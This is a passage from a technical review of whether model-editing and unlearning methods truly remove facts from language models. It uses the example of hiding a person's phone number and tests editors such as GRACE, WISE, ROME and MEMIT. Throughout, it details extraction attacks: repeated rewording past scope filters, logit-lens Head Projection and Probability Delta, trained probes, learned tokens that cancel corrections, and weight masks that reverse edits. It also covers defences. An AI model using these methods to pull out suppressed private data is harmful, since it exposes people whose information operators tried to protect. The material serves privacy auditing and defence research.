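GRACE's scores on the last two rows are the same as the unedited model's, so its codebook almost certainly wasn't activated. On undated prompts, the scores matched for all three models and all three datasets in the comparison. GRACE did better on paraphrases with a dataset derived from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false edits. It beat all three unedited models there, but scored only 20.7% with GPT-J, 7.3% with Llama-3 and 3.2% with GPT-2 XL. WISE also failed on the edited wording, so its row is evidence of failed edits, not of a leaky scope test.

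*CRANE* (2026) found the same pattern in models that also process images. GRACE succeeded on 91.2% of the original queries, but on only 0.2% with reworded text and 0.3% with a different photo of the same thing. According to *CRANE*, a new photo bypasses the codebook and the model falls back on its original knowledge. WISE succeeded on only 46.3% of the original queries, but its success rate was 37.8% with reworded text and 49.7% with a new photo.

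WISE's results vary widely with the model and the dataset. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, reports its scores after 2,000 edits. On CounterFact, WISE gave the new answer on nearly every edited prompt, but on paraphrases it did so 44% of the time with GPT-J, 86% with Qwen2.5-7B and 31% with Mistral-7B. On zsRE, the same three models scored between 93% and 99.7% on paraphrases, so a test on that dataset alone would have made WISE look almost completely reliable.

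Results also depend on how researchers score an edit. In a separate test of 147 edits to GPT-J, 141 WISE edits were successful by the editing toolkit's own measure, but only 66.7% produced the right answer when Singh had the model generate text. Singh attributes this gap to WISE having to route each query while it generates. GRACE scored zero on CounterFact in Singh's tests, even on the edited prompts, while other studies report scores above 90%. The implementations or scoring rules must differ, so I wouldn't treat any one of these figures as GRACE's leak rate. The studies do agree that GRACE generalises very poorly to new wordings.

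### Why new wordings get through

GRACE compares hidden states, which depend heavily on the words in a prompt. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The hidden state for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" is often closer to that of the edited prompt than the hidden state for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. With a small radius, the editor misses the Pittsburgh paraphrase, but with a radius large enough to include it, the editor also changes the answer for Portsmouth.

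Their remedy is a small added network that maps hidden states into a new space, where paraphrases lie close together and lookalikes lie far apart. Each edit gets its own threshold, equal to the distance from the edit to its farthest known paraphrase plus a margin. The margin is necessary because new paraphrases, including any an attacker writes, tend to lie further from the edit than the ones used in training.

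Storing many paraphrases of each edit is another option, but it has drawbacks in GRACE. Rizwan and colleagues report that 300 CounterFact edits needed 1,682 codebook entries. When entries with different answers lie close together, GRACE has to shrink their radii, which can break edits that used to work. An operator who adds a correction for one person's number could therefore lose the protection for someone else's.

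Operators can also make the scope test broader. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) tried a router that applied an edit whenever its subject appeared in the prompt. It was right on only 79% of a set of tricky prompts, compared with about 99% for a better router, because it also applied edits to unrelated questions about the same subject. Those errors might be worth accepting to protect a private phone number, since giving out the switchboard number unnecessarily does little harm. But the rule would still miss a question that identified Dr Ruiz by job and workplace instead of by name.

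Scope tests can also fail when a question is in another language. *ICCU* (2026) tested a classifier that blocks questions about supposedly forgotten material. It handled paraphrases well but did much worse on questions in other languages. *ICCU*'s own method stayed stable across the languages tested, which the paper attributes to a multilingual embedding model. A classifier with good English scores may therefore still be weak in other languages, though translation doesn't get past every scope test.

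### What the benchmarks leave out

Singh also argues that current benchmarks can't measure scope decisions. To test this, Singh built an editor called INLAY, which leaves the model frozen, stores each edit as a row in a table, and raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens when a question matches. Singh ran every available action on each of 1,689 queries from three datasets: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over retrieved evidence, or abstaining and letting the base model answer.

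A perfect router, which picked the best action for each query, succeeded on 78.74% of queries. A fixed rule that never abstained did exactly as well. Abstaining worked on only 19 queries, and another action also worked on each of those. The correct answer to every query was the one after the edit, so sending a query to the base model was almost always wrong, and a scope test that treated every query as in scope would not have lowered the success rate.

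Singh then removed the relevant edit from the table for half the queries, so that abstaining became the right choice for them. The perfect router now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points, and abstaining was the only successful action on 52 queries. Singh warns that the setup is artificial and doesn't cover adversarial paraphrases.

The claim is broader than the experiment, whose 1,689 queries did not include CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. An edit should leave the answers to these prompts unchanged, and Singh's own tables include a score for them. A scope test can do badly on such prompts by firing too often. *When to Write and When to Suppress* reports that one router, the best on CounterFact by another measure, fired on so many neighbours that its locality fell to 0.49.

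A memory-based editor can get an excellent paraphrase score by applying its edits to almost any prompt. If an operator who wants to keep an answer secret then tightens the scope test to make the chatbot usable, more paraphrases will get past the editor than the published score suggests. Paraphrase and locality scores are informative only when both are reported at the same threshold.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

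Even a low miss rate offers limited protection if users can ask as often as they like. Suppose each new wording has the same probability $p$ of getting past the scope test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ wordings gets through is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$ and 20 tries, the chance of at least one miss is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The table also covers a lower miss rate and the 14.5% miss rate of SERAC's default classifier on hard questions.

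| Miss rate per wording | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 14.5% | 14.5% | 54% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

These are the chances of reaching the base model, which may not give the original answer. If it gives that answer to only half the wordings that reach it, and each wording is again independent, the chance of recovering the answer is about 40% rather than 64%. If the base model never learned the number, more tries won't help.

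The attacker also has to recognise when an attack has succeeded. If a system gives the same switchboard number 19 times and a different number once, the different one may be easy to spot, but the model could have made it up.

*Leak@k* (2025) criticises tests of unlearned models on similar grounds. Averaging leakage over single answers hides how it grows with repeated sampling. With SERAC and GRACE, an attacker has to reword the question to get a new try at the scope test, since the same input gets the same decision.

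Independence is probably a poor assumption, because facts differ in how well their edits generalise. Suppose that 90% of edits never miss and the other 10% miss half of all wordings. The average miss rate is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed for about 10% of facts rather than 64%. For people whose numbers are in that 10%, though, at least one try is almost certain to succeed. If the tries on any one fact are independent, differences between facts always lower the average success rate in this way, because $(1-p)^n$ is convex in $p$.

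The available evidence does show clustering. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores its updates in embeddings that short word sequences activate. It tested 4,000 new paraphrases after 2,000 edits. The 1.95% that failed to activate any update for their fact accounted for 50.36% of all failures. *User as Engram* (2026), which uses a similar memory, stored each fact with one wording. One fact carried over to four of five paraphrases, and another to only one of five. Success depended on whether the paraphrase ended in the same words as the original. That test covered just four facts, so it illustrates the problem but is too small to show how large the problem is.

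Clustering can also help the attacker. If a scope test tends to miss a particular sentence pattern or language, someone who discovers this on one fact can use it on others. An attacker can also learn from failed tries and move to more distant wordings, so the relevant $p$ may be much higher than a benchmark's average. Benchmark paraphrases are often generated automatically, for example by back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back), and aren't written to evade a filter. The 64% figure is therefore not a forecast for any real system, but it shows why an operator needs to know the miss rate for each protected fact under deliberate rewording and should limit how many attempts a user gets.

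### Detecting and reversing in-context edits

With in-context editing, the base model itself answers after reading a correction in its prompt. Even when the correction works, the output may still contain traces of the original answer. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, studied this to help users detect false information that a service or an intruder had secretly added to their prompts, and recover the model's own answer. The same methods would work against an operator who adds a correction to protect someone's privacy.

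For detection, they assumed that the user could see only the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. They trained a logistic regression classifier on those ten numbers for 1,000 edited and 1,000 unedited prompts, and tested it on another 1,000 of each. Its F1 score, which combines the share of edits it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 86.5% for GPT2-XL, 82.8% for GPT-J and 83.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

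The edited prompts in the test contained a long series of demonstrations and averaged 877 tokens, while the plain questions averaged about eight, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that some long text came before the question. Many chatbots put long instructions before every question, and the study doesn't establish how well the method would pick out a correction among them.

Token probabilities can also reveal the original answer. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the model's original top answers were still among the ten most likely tokens after the edit. An attacker with an attack budget of ten could submit all ten tokens and would usually be right. This applies only to the first token of the answer, and an attacker seeking a phone number would have to get several tokens right. Withholding token probabilities prevents this particular attack.

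Youssef and colleagues then tried to cancel the edits. They inserted extra tokens between the correction and the question, and trained the embeddings of these tokens so that the model would answer as if the correction weren't there. If $P_o$ is the model's output distribution for the plain question, $P_r$ the one for the correction, the added tokens and the question together, and $P_n$ the one for the added tokens and the question alone, training minimises

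$$\mathrm{KL}[P_r \,\|\, P_o] + \mathrm{KL}[P_n \,\|\, P_o]$$

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term restores the original output, and the second keeps the tokens from disturbing questions that have no correction.

Without these tokens, the edited prompts produced the model's original first token at most 2.2% of the time. With them, the average rose to 81% for GPT-J and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT2-XL averaged 67% and varied a lot between runs. As a side effect, the tokens changed between 9% and 16% of answers to unedited questions.

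These learned tokens are vectors that match no word in the vocabulary, so a user can't type them. Youssef and colleagues needed white-box access to train them and add them to the model. Someone with that access could leave the correction out, as the previous section explained. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the correction hadn't displaced the original answer.

A search for ordinary tokens with the same effect, which a user could in principle type, failed almost completely on Llama-3.1-8B, where no run restored more than 0.9% of outputs. The best runs restored 79% on GPT2-XL and 73% on GPT-J, but many others found nothing useful. The special marker for the start of a text often worked on these two older models, perhaps because it had signalled a fresh context during training, but it didn't help on Llama. The search used white-box access, so these figures don't measure what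 a text-only user could achieve.

### The case for judging a system by its outputs

An operator may not need to remove anything from the weights if the people who might want the original answer can only use an API. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* and test very simple filters. They use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. A model first learns all of them, then has to "forget" 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) while still answering questions about the rest.

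Prompting the model to forget the authors did not change its answers. Filtering the finished answers worked much better. Each cell below gives the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system refused, followed by the share of other questions it still answered correctly.

| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
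| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained for the task | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Search for the author's name | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

With 10 authors, the untrained LLaMA filter blocked nearly everything it should have, but it also blocked most of what it shouldn't, so a filter can't be judged by blocking alone. The name search did very well because almost every TOFU question is about exactly one author and includes that author's name. Thaker and colleagues present this as a weakness of the benchmark and don't recommend name searches in general.

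They argue for filters based on what an attacker can access. Later changes to a model can't remove information from a copy of the weights that an attacker already has. Forgetting therefore matters for data privacy only when the operator has kept the weights private and people use the model through an API. An API user sees only outputs, and a filter can produce the same outputs as a retrained model. They add that no one has conclusively shown that fine-tuning is harder to get around than filtering.

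I think this is right, but it depends heavily on how the user behaves. Thaker and colleagues assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions about the protected material but doesn't design inputs to defeat the filter or adapt them to earlier answers. The repeated rewording described above already violates that assumption. The argument also doesn't cover private weights that later leak. A filter would then offer no protection, while a successful change to the weights might still offer some.

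They also found that the form of a question can make an output filter useless. In a multiple-choice test on hazardous knowledge, the model answered with only a single letter, which gave the filter nothing to detect, so they had to filter the questions instead. A filter that looks for Dr Ruiz's number in the output would fail in the same way on a yes/no question about the number.

Later work has confirmed that good scores on ordinary questions don't mean a method will withstand determined users. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) made simple, harmless changes to the questions in popular benchmarks and found that supposedly forgotten information was still accessible. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a method that changes the weights scored 0.999 out of 1 for forgetting on ordinary questions. Yet 74.7% of reworded attempts, across 40 questions and eight types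 of attack, succeeded against it, though the threshold was low because a partial leak could count as a success. This supports Thaker and colleagues' point that changing the weights doesn't guarantee better protection than filters, although it doesn't show that filters work well.

Some newer evaluations include this problem in their design. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) checks a model's draft answers against stored material that they shouldn't reveal, and reports leakage separately for direct and indirect questions about the same knowledge.

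*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes a text-only attack that uses a model's refusals to work out which question its operator wanted it to forget. That question may be sensitive, for instance if it links a named person to an illness. According to the paper, the attack may work less well against methods that leave no distinctive mark on the output. A plausible replacement answer, such as a switchboard number, is less conspicuous than a refusal, so memory-based editing may resist this attack better than blocking does.

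## Tests that read hidden states after an edit

An attacker can't detach a weight edit as they could a memory-based one, but they can still run the edited model and inspect the hidden states it computes before giving its new answer. Patil and colleagues established the method for such tests in 2023. They attacked only weight edits, so their results mainly measure how much protection an operator gains by choosing weight editing over memory-based editing. Some of their numbers can also be used to make a prediction about memory-based editors.

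### Reading an answer before the last layer

A model normally applies its output matrix only to the final hidden state. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer $l$:

$$D^{(l)} = \text{softmax}(W_y h^l)$$

Applying the model's output matrix to a layer's hidden state gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at that layer. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the intermediate states are partly in a form that the output matrix can decode. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes these readings as gradually converging on the model's final output.

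Suppose an operator edits a 28-layer model so that it completes "Barcelona is a city in" with "France" instead of "Spain". An attacker who applies the lens might see something like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Probability of "Spain" | Change from the layer before | Rank of "Spain" | Probability of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3% | +2 points | 6 | 4% |
| 18 | 14% | +11 points | 2 | 9% |
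| 19 | 17% | +3 points | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | −12 points | 4 | 41% |
| 21 | 1% | −4 points | 9 | 63% |
| 28 (output) | 0.01% | about 0 | 600 | 97% |

Someone who sees only the output, even with the ten most likely tokens, won't find "Spain". Someone who reads layers 18 to 20 will.

Patil and colleagues built two white-box attacks on this pattern. The Head Projection attack collects the $k$ most probable tokens at each of a set of layers $L$:

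$$C = \bigcup_{l \in L} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(l)}\big)$$

An attacker who takes the top four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21 has up to 20 candidates. In the invented example, "Spain" is one of them because it ranks in the top four at three of those layers.

The Probability Delta attack looks for sudden changes in token probabilities between neighbouring layers. It ranks tokens by $D^{(l+1)} - D^{(l)}$ and takes those whose probability rose most, fell most, or both. If the edit suppresses an answer late in the network, the answer's probability may rise and then fall, as it does for "Spain" at layers 18 and 20. On GPT-J, the attack worked best with the two tokens that rose most at each of ten layers.

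Their third attack, Input Rephrasing, is black-box. A separate model paraphrases the edited question, and the attacker samples several answers to each paraphrase. Four paraphrases with five answers each gave the best results for a budget of 20.

### Why the attacker gets several guesses

Patil and colleagues give three reasons for allowing $B$ candidates. An attacker may try every candidate as a password, or harass someone at several possible addresses. The "attacker" may also be the person the information is about, or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants to confirm that nobody can extract it. Someone who asked for the deletion of a work address is unlikely to be satisfied if a simple procedure always produces a short list of addresses that includes it.

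If $y_i$ is the original answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the set of candidates for that question, the score over $N$ questions is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't. A score of 38% at $B = 20$ therefore means that the list of 20 contained the right answer for 38% of the facts. The attacker may still not know which of the 20 it is.

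An operator could reduce this score to zero by destroying the model. To rule that out, Patil and colleagues also measured how much each edit lowered the model's accuracy on other, randomly chosen facts and on neighbouring facts, which share the edited fact's relation and true answer.

### What the attacks recovered

The main experiments used GPT-J and edited one fact at a time, with ROME at layer 6 or MEMIT at layers 5 to 7. The facts included 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. Each had a single-token answer that GPT-J, before editing, gave in its generated text and assigned a probability of at least 2%. Patil and colleagues used a separate set of 100 facts to choose which layers to attack.

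The first experiment used ROME to make the model reply with the meaningless word "dummy" to CounterFact prompts. By the usual measure, these edits achieved 99.6% of the possible change in probability. With 20 candidates, Probability Delta still recovered 38% of the original answers, Head Projection 37% and Input Rephrasing 29%. A single guess from Probability Delta was right 18% of the time. Going beyond 20 candidates hardly helped any of the attacks. Training the model to say "I don't know" instead raised recovery by the two white-box attacks to 55% and 56%.

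Head Projection worked best at layers 17 to 21, and Probability Delta at layers 8, 9 and 16 to 23. All of these layers come after the edit, so the attacks found the original answer in states that the edit had already affected, not in the earlier states, which are identical in the edited and unedited models. Later parts of the network must therefore still have been contributing to that answer.

Patil and colleagues then compared six training objectives for the edit. The table gives the percentage of original answers that each attack recovered from GPT-J after ROME edits, with 20 candidates.

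| Goal of the edit | CounterFact: Head Projection | CounterFact: Probability Delta | CounterFact: Rephrasing | zsRE: Head Projection | zsRE: Probability Delta | zsRE: Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the original answer improbable | 22 | 25 | 23 | 41 | 44 | 16 |
| Reply "dummy" | 37 | 38 | 29 | 37 | 59 | 13 |
| Give a false answer | 99 | 99.8 | 20 | 21 | 45 | 10 |
| Keep the original out of the top tokens at many layers | 4 | 20 | 28 | 31 | 57 | 19 |
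| Make the readings at many layers uninformative | 2 | 2 | 28 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Make the original improbable for paraphrases too | 56 | 61 | 29 | 85 | 85 | 29 |

MEMIT was mostly worse at hiding answers. After GPT-J was edited with MEMIT to reply "dummy" to zsRE questions, Head Projection recovered 89% of the original answers. Spreading an edit over several layers may make the original easier to find, but MEMIT's edits also damaged neighbouring facts less, so they may just have been weaker.

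### Why false answers hid so little

The third row is the closest to the phone number example, in which the operator trains the model to give a different answer. Patil and colleagues included it only for comparison, since operators don't usually want a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions. But the result is relevant here because a switchboard number would be a harmless replacement. On CounterFact, the original answer remained in the hidden states almost every time after the model was edited to give a false one.

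They don't explain why the rate was so much lower on zsRE, at 21% and 45%. The dataset can't be the whole reason, because MEMIT edits with false answers left 90% and 81% recoverable on zsRE. The strength of the edit doesn't explain it either, since ROME achieved over 99% of the possible change on both datasets. Recovery also depends on the model. With ROME on CounterFact, the attacks recovered over 99% from GPT2-XL but only about 64% from Llama-2-7B.

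One possible explanation is that CounterFact's false answers are usually of the same kind as the true ones, such as one country for another. An edit that pushes the hidden state towards "some country" could keep the original answer near the top of the list. Another is that zsRE prompts are full questions, and GPT-J may prepare a one-word answer less strongly after a question than in the middle of a sentence. Running the attacks on the unedited model with both datasets would help test the second explanation.

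For CounterFact, the study contains something close to such a run. Patil and colleagues tried to make the readings uninformative through constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training with a limit on how far the weights can move. The edit failed. The original answer's probability fell by 0.00% and accuracy on other facts didn't change, so the model was in effect still the unedited GPT-J. Head Projection recovered 99.3% of the answers from it, and rephrasing recovered 75.8%.

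Compared with that baseline, training in a false answer with ROME cut the success rate of rephrasing from 76% to 20%. It made almost no difference to an attacker reading the hidden states with Head Projection, who still recovered 99.2% of the facts. An operator who tested only the model's outputs would see the improvement against rephrasing but miss this remaining leak.

### The same attack on a memory-based editor

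The failed edit also suggests that Head Projection would work against some memory-based editors. The attack reads layers 17 to 21 of GPT-J. An editor that changes the model only after layer 21 leaves those five states unchanged, so the attack would collect the same candidates as from the base model. For facts like these, it should succeed about 99% of the time. T-Patcher would be one such editor, because it adds its neurons to the last layer.

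WISE worked best on Llama-2-7B when it edited layer 26. On that model, Patil and colleagues' attack reads layers 23 to 27, so at least three of the five hidden states come before the edit takes effect. Patil and colleagues give no result for an unedited Llama-2-7B that could be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed against WISE. SERAC doesn't run the base model on an in-scope question, so there are no hidden states to read.

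An attacker with all the files can remove the edit, so the prediction matters mainly when someone can read the hidden states but cannot change the system. This could happen if a service stores the hidden states and they leak.

### Defending the hidden states

The most effective defence trained the edit against the lens itself. It maximises the entropy of the readings at a set of layers,

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{y} D^{(l)}_y \log D^{(l)}_y$$

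which is highest when every token is equally likely, so that the top of the list no longer means anything. With ROME on GPT-J, this brought both white-box attacks down to between 2% and 3% on both datasets. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the "dummy" edits.

A simpler defence only penalised the original answer for appearing among the top tokens. On CounterFact, it reduced Head Projection's success rate to 4%, but Probability Delta still succeeded 20% of the time, and 57% of the time on zsRE. An edit can keep a token just below the cut-off at every layer while the rise and fall in its probability across layers remains detectable.

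Even the entropy defence's success depended on the model and the editor. On GPT2-XL with ROME, Head Projection's recovery rate fell to 6%, but Probability Delta still recovered 41%. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the two attacks recovered 34% and 39% of the CounterFact answers. On Llama-2-7B they recovered only 3% and 5%, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 17 points.

Rephrasing the question still recovered overridden facts 28% of the time from the best-defended GPT-J on CounterFact and 53% from Llama-2-7B, so those facts were evidently still in the model. The defence had flattened the hidden-state readings for one prompt, but a different prompt produced different hidden states.

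Adding paraphrases to the edit, the obvious defence against rephrasing, didn't help. On CounterFact, rephrasing succeeded 29% of the time against this defence and 23% against the same objective without the paraphrases. The defence protected the exact paraphrases used in training but didn't carry over to new ones. A more aggressive version lowered the attack's success but also reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts by 28 points. The added paraphrases also made the white-box attacks much more successful, perhaps because an edit that has to cover many wordings changes each of them less. In their conference slides, Patil and colleagues describe the task as a combination of paraphrasing and adversarial robustness, and adversarial robustness is a hard problem well beyond model editing.

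### What single-token tests leave open

These experiments show that an edit can pass the usual tests while the original answer can still be read from the model's hidden states. They provide weaker evidence about how much personal information an attacker would get, partly because every answer was a single token.

A phone number takes several tokens. If each digit is its own token, a list of 20 candidates for the next token could contain all ten digits, so finding the correct digit there would not show that the model still holds the number. If digits are grouped in threes, a nine-digit number needs three correct groups. With 20 candidates for each group, there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ possible numbers, far fewer than the billion possible nine-digit numbers but still too many to call. Patil and colleagues suggest that an attacker could apply the lens one token at a time or use it to rank a list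 of plausible answers. Ranking would suit an attacker who already has a short list of numbers.

The attacker in these tests also knows which question to ask, and the model is known to have the answer. Before any edits, GPT-J could answer only 34% of the single-token CounterFact prompts and 25% of the single-token zsRE prompts. An attacker who doesn't know whether the model ever memorised a number gets 20 candidates either way. Some answers may also be easy to guess without the model, since a list of 20 common countries or languages would cover many of the facts in CounterFact.

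Finally, the largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and all three are several generations old.

### Later tests with the logit lens

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the approach on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that here adds a rank-one change to the weights, much like ROME. When the edit only made the original answer improbable, white-box attacks with 20 candidates recovered 30% of the answers. Keeping the answer out of the top tokens at many layers cut this to 3.6%.

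Rephrasing attacks succeeded more often when the attacker changed both the image and the question (45.5%) than when they changed only the image (32%) or only the question (39%). Defending the hidden states lowered the 45.5% to 15.7%, whereas in the 2023 study it had done little against rephrasing. The two studies differ in model, dataset and editing method, so it isn't clear which of these made the defence work against rephrasing. The edits also resisted attack better in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA than in the 7-billion one, though two sizes of one model are weak evidence of a trend.

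The lens can also help explain why the original fact survives. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) used it to separate what the attention and feed-forward parts contribute to an answer's score after ROME and MEMIT edits. After the edited layer, the feed-forward contributions followed broadly similar paths for edited and original facts. The edit amplified the signal at its own layer, and attention in later layers then responded much more strongly than usual. On this account, the model gives the new answer because its signal is stronger, and the original is suppressed but not erased. This fits the 2023 finding that the original answer reappears many layers after the edit.

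Some lens readings give no evidence about the original answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tracked the replacement answer through the layers after edits to the first step of two-step questions. By the final layer, its median rank had improved from 1,072 to 34. The edit therefore reached the model's internal computation, but the new answer's higher rank doesn't show what happened to the original answer.

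*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested unlearning methods that deliberately push hidden states in a chosen direction. On one multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the base model scored 43.3%, while one family of unlearned models scored between 25% and 27%. The logit lens did no better on the unlearned models, but this is weak counter-evidence because those lens scores come from the last layer, where the lens is the same as the model's ordinary output, so they could hardly have differed. The paper concludes that unlearned models remain vulnerable to attempts to recover their knowledge, especially by changing the weights.

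### Trained probes

The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to hidden states. A probe is a separate model, usually a small linear classifier, trained to predict a particular property from hidden states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes found information missing from the next-token predictions, including the correct answer when the model had given a made-up one.

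The two-word example from earlier shows how this can happen. The hidden state $(2, 1)$ gave "Spain" a score of 2 and "France" a score of 1, and the hidden state $(5, 4)$ would give them scores of 5 and 4. "Spain" leads by one point in both cases, so softmax gives it the same 73%. If a model stored information in the difference between these two states, neither its output nor the logit lens would reveal it, because both use the same matrix, but a probe could still learn to tell the states apart.

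*Do LLMs Really Forget?* turns this into a theorem. Let $S$ be the secret, $v$ a direction in the hidden state, and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for each value of the secret. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unevenly a step along $v$ changes the scores of different tokens. Under some assumptions about noise, the information that the output $Z$ reveals about the secret in a given context $C$ satisfies

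$$I(S; Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

If every score changes by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the output reveals nothing. The lower bound on the information in the hidden state doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The theorem proves that the hidden state can retain all the information while the output reveals none of it, but not that any particular edit has this result.

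A similar gap appears without editing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Early in training, a probe could detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's output did not yet reflect it. The probe and the output matrix were reading the hidden state along different directions.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained a probe on each layer that can write out whole answers. Each probe started as a copy of the model's output matrix, was trained on 80% of the supposedly forgotten material, and was tested on the other 20%. For one question about a news story, the right answer was 2005. Three unlearned versions of LLaMA-2-7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes at layer 28 recovered 2005 from all three. The probes also recovered a good deal of hazardous biology knowledge after unlearning with a method that had looked safe under weaker,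 linear probes.

Some of this recovery may come from what the probes learned in training. One test used TOFU with 20 authors to forget, so a probe trained on 320 of the 400 questions about them may learn facts that help with the rest. Running the same probe on a model that had never seen the authors would measure this effect. The study tested unlearning by fine-tuning, so it isn't direct evidence about ROME or MEMIT.

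Its proposed remedy trains the model to defeat the probes while it unlearns. This beat the other methods on most measures but didn't erase the information. With 64 attempts at each author question, the model still had a leakage score of 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) designed a probe that can succeed only by detecting a general mark of memorisation in a model's hidden states. They collected texts that the model can recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, and paired each with a similar text they wrote, which the model can't recite. They trained the probe to tell the two kinds apart on all but one pair and then tested it on the remaining pair, so it couldn't succeed by learning the particular texts.

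They also ran the probe after using MEMIT to edit the weights of a small transformer that had memorised nine invented secrets. The edit reduced the probability of recall from 0.978 to 0.000084, but the probe was still right every time. They got a similar result when they trained a model that had memorised the secrets to imitate one that never had. The trained model's recall almost disappeared, but the probe scored 92.2% on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the model it imitated.

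The probe detects signs that a model has memorised a text, but it doesn't recover the text itself. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe reads at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model went on reciting almost as before. So an auditor could use the probe to challenge a claim of deletion, but an attacker couldn't use it to read out a phone number. The evidence from Pythia-70M is weaker than that from the small testbed. After four standard unlearning methods, the probe scored between 85.7% and 92.9% at the deepest layer. Those results could be chance, because a closely related score reached 92.9% at its 95th percentile when the labels were randomly shuffled.

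Probes can also make a failed deletion look successful. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to hide the mark from their probe, and at the deepest layer the probe's accuracy fell to zero. But the training had flipped the mark without removing it, so reversing the probe's yes/no answers would make them all correct. When the training also covered the average over all token positions, a linear probe's accuracy at the third layer fell to 54.8%, close to guessing, but the best non-linear classifier still reached 78.9% there.

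## Tests that reverse an edit by changing the weights

An attacker who has an edited model's weights can change them as well as read them. They can easily reverse a memory-based edit, because removing the added part restores the base model exactly. ROME and MEMIT overwrite the original matrix, so an operator can distribute the edited model without it. If the base model is public, as Llama is, an attacker can still download it and ask for the original answer. Several recent studies have tried to recover that answer from the edited weights.

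### One mask for many edits

A binary mask is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as a weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights that line up with a one and sets the rest to zero. *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes a search for a single mask that undoes many edits. No such mask should exist if every edit altered the matrix in its own way.

For ROME, the study made 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact, each with its own edited matrix $\hat{W}_i$. During training, the model computed with $\hat{W}_i \odot K$, using the same mask $K$ for every edit. Training changed only the mask, which could delete weights but not restore the original ones.

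Three terms guided the training. The restoration term compares the original answer $o$ with the replacement answer $o^*$ for a prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}} = -\big[\log P(o \mid x) - \log P(o^* \mid x)\big]$$

Training pushes this below $-\delta$. With $\delta = 3$, the original has to become about 20 times as probable as the replacement. The sparsity term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the share of weights that the mask deletes, with a target of at most $S_{\max} = 10\%$. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the masked model's output distribution is from the base model's, so that the mask can't succeed by wrecking the model. Together they give

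$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} - S_{\max}) + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}} + \delta)$$

where $\beta$ is a weight. The sparsity and restoration terms add nothing once the mask meets their targets.

For MEMIT, the study edited 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask on the last of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 other edits. The results below give the figure for training edits first, then for unseen edits.

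| Editor and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Original preferred to replacement | Same top answer as base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% / 82% | 78% / 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% / 79% | 75% / 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% / 68% | 77% / 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% / 74% | 81% / 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% / 78% | 67% / 65% |
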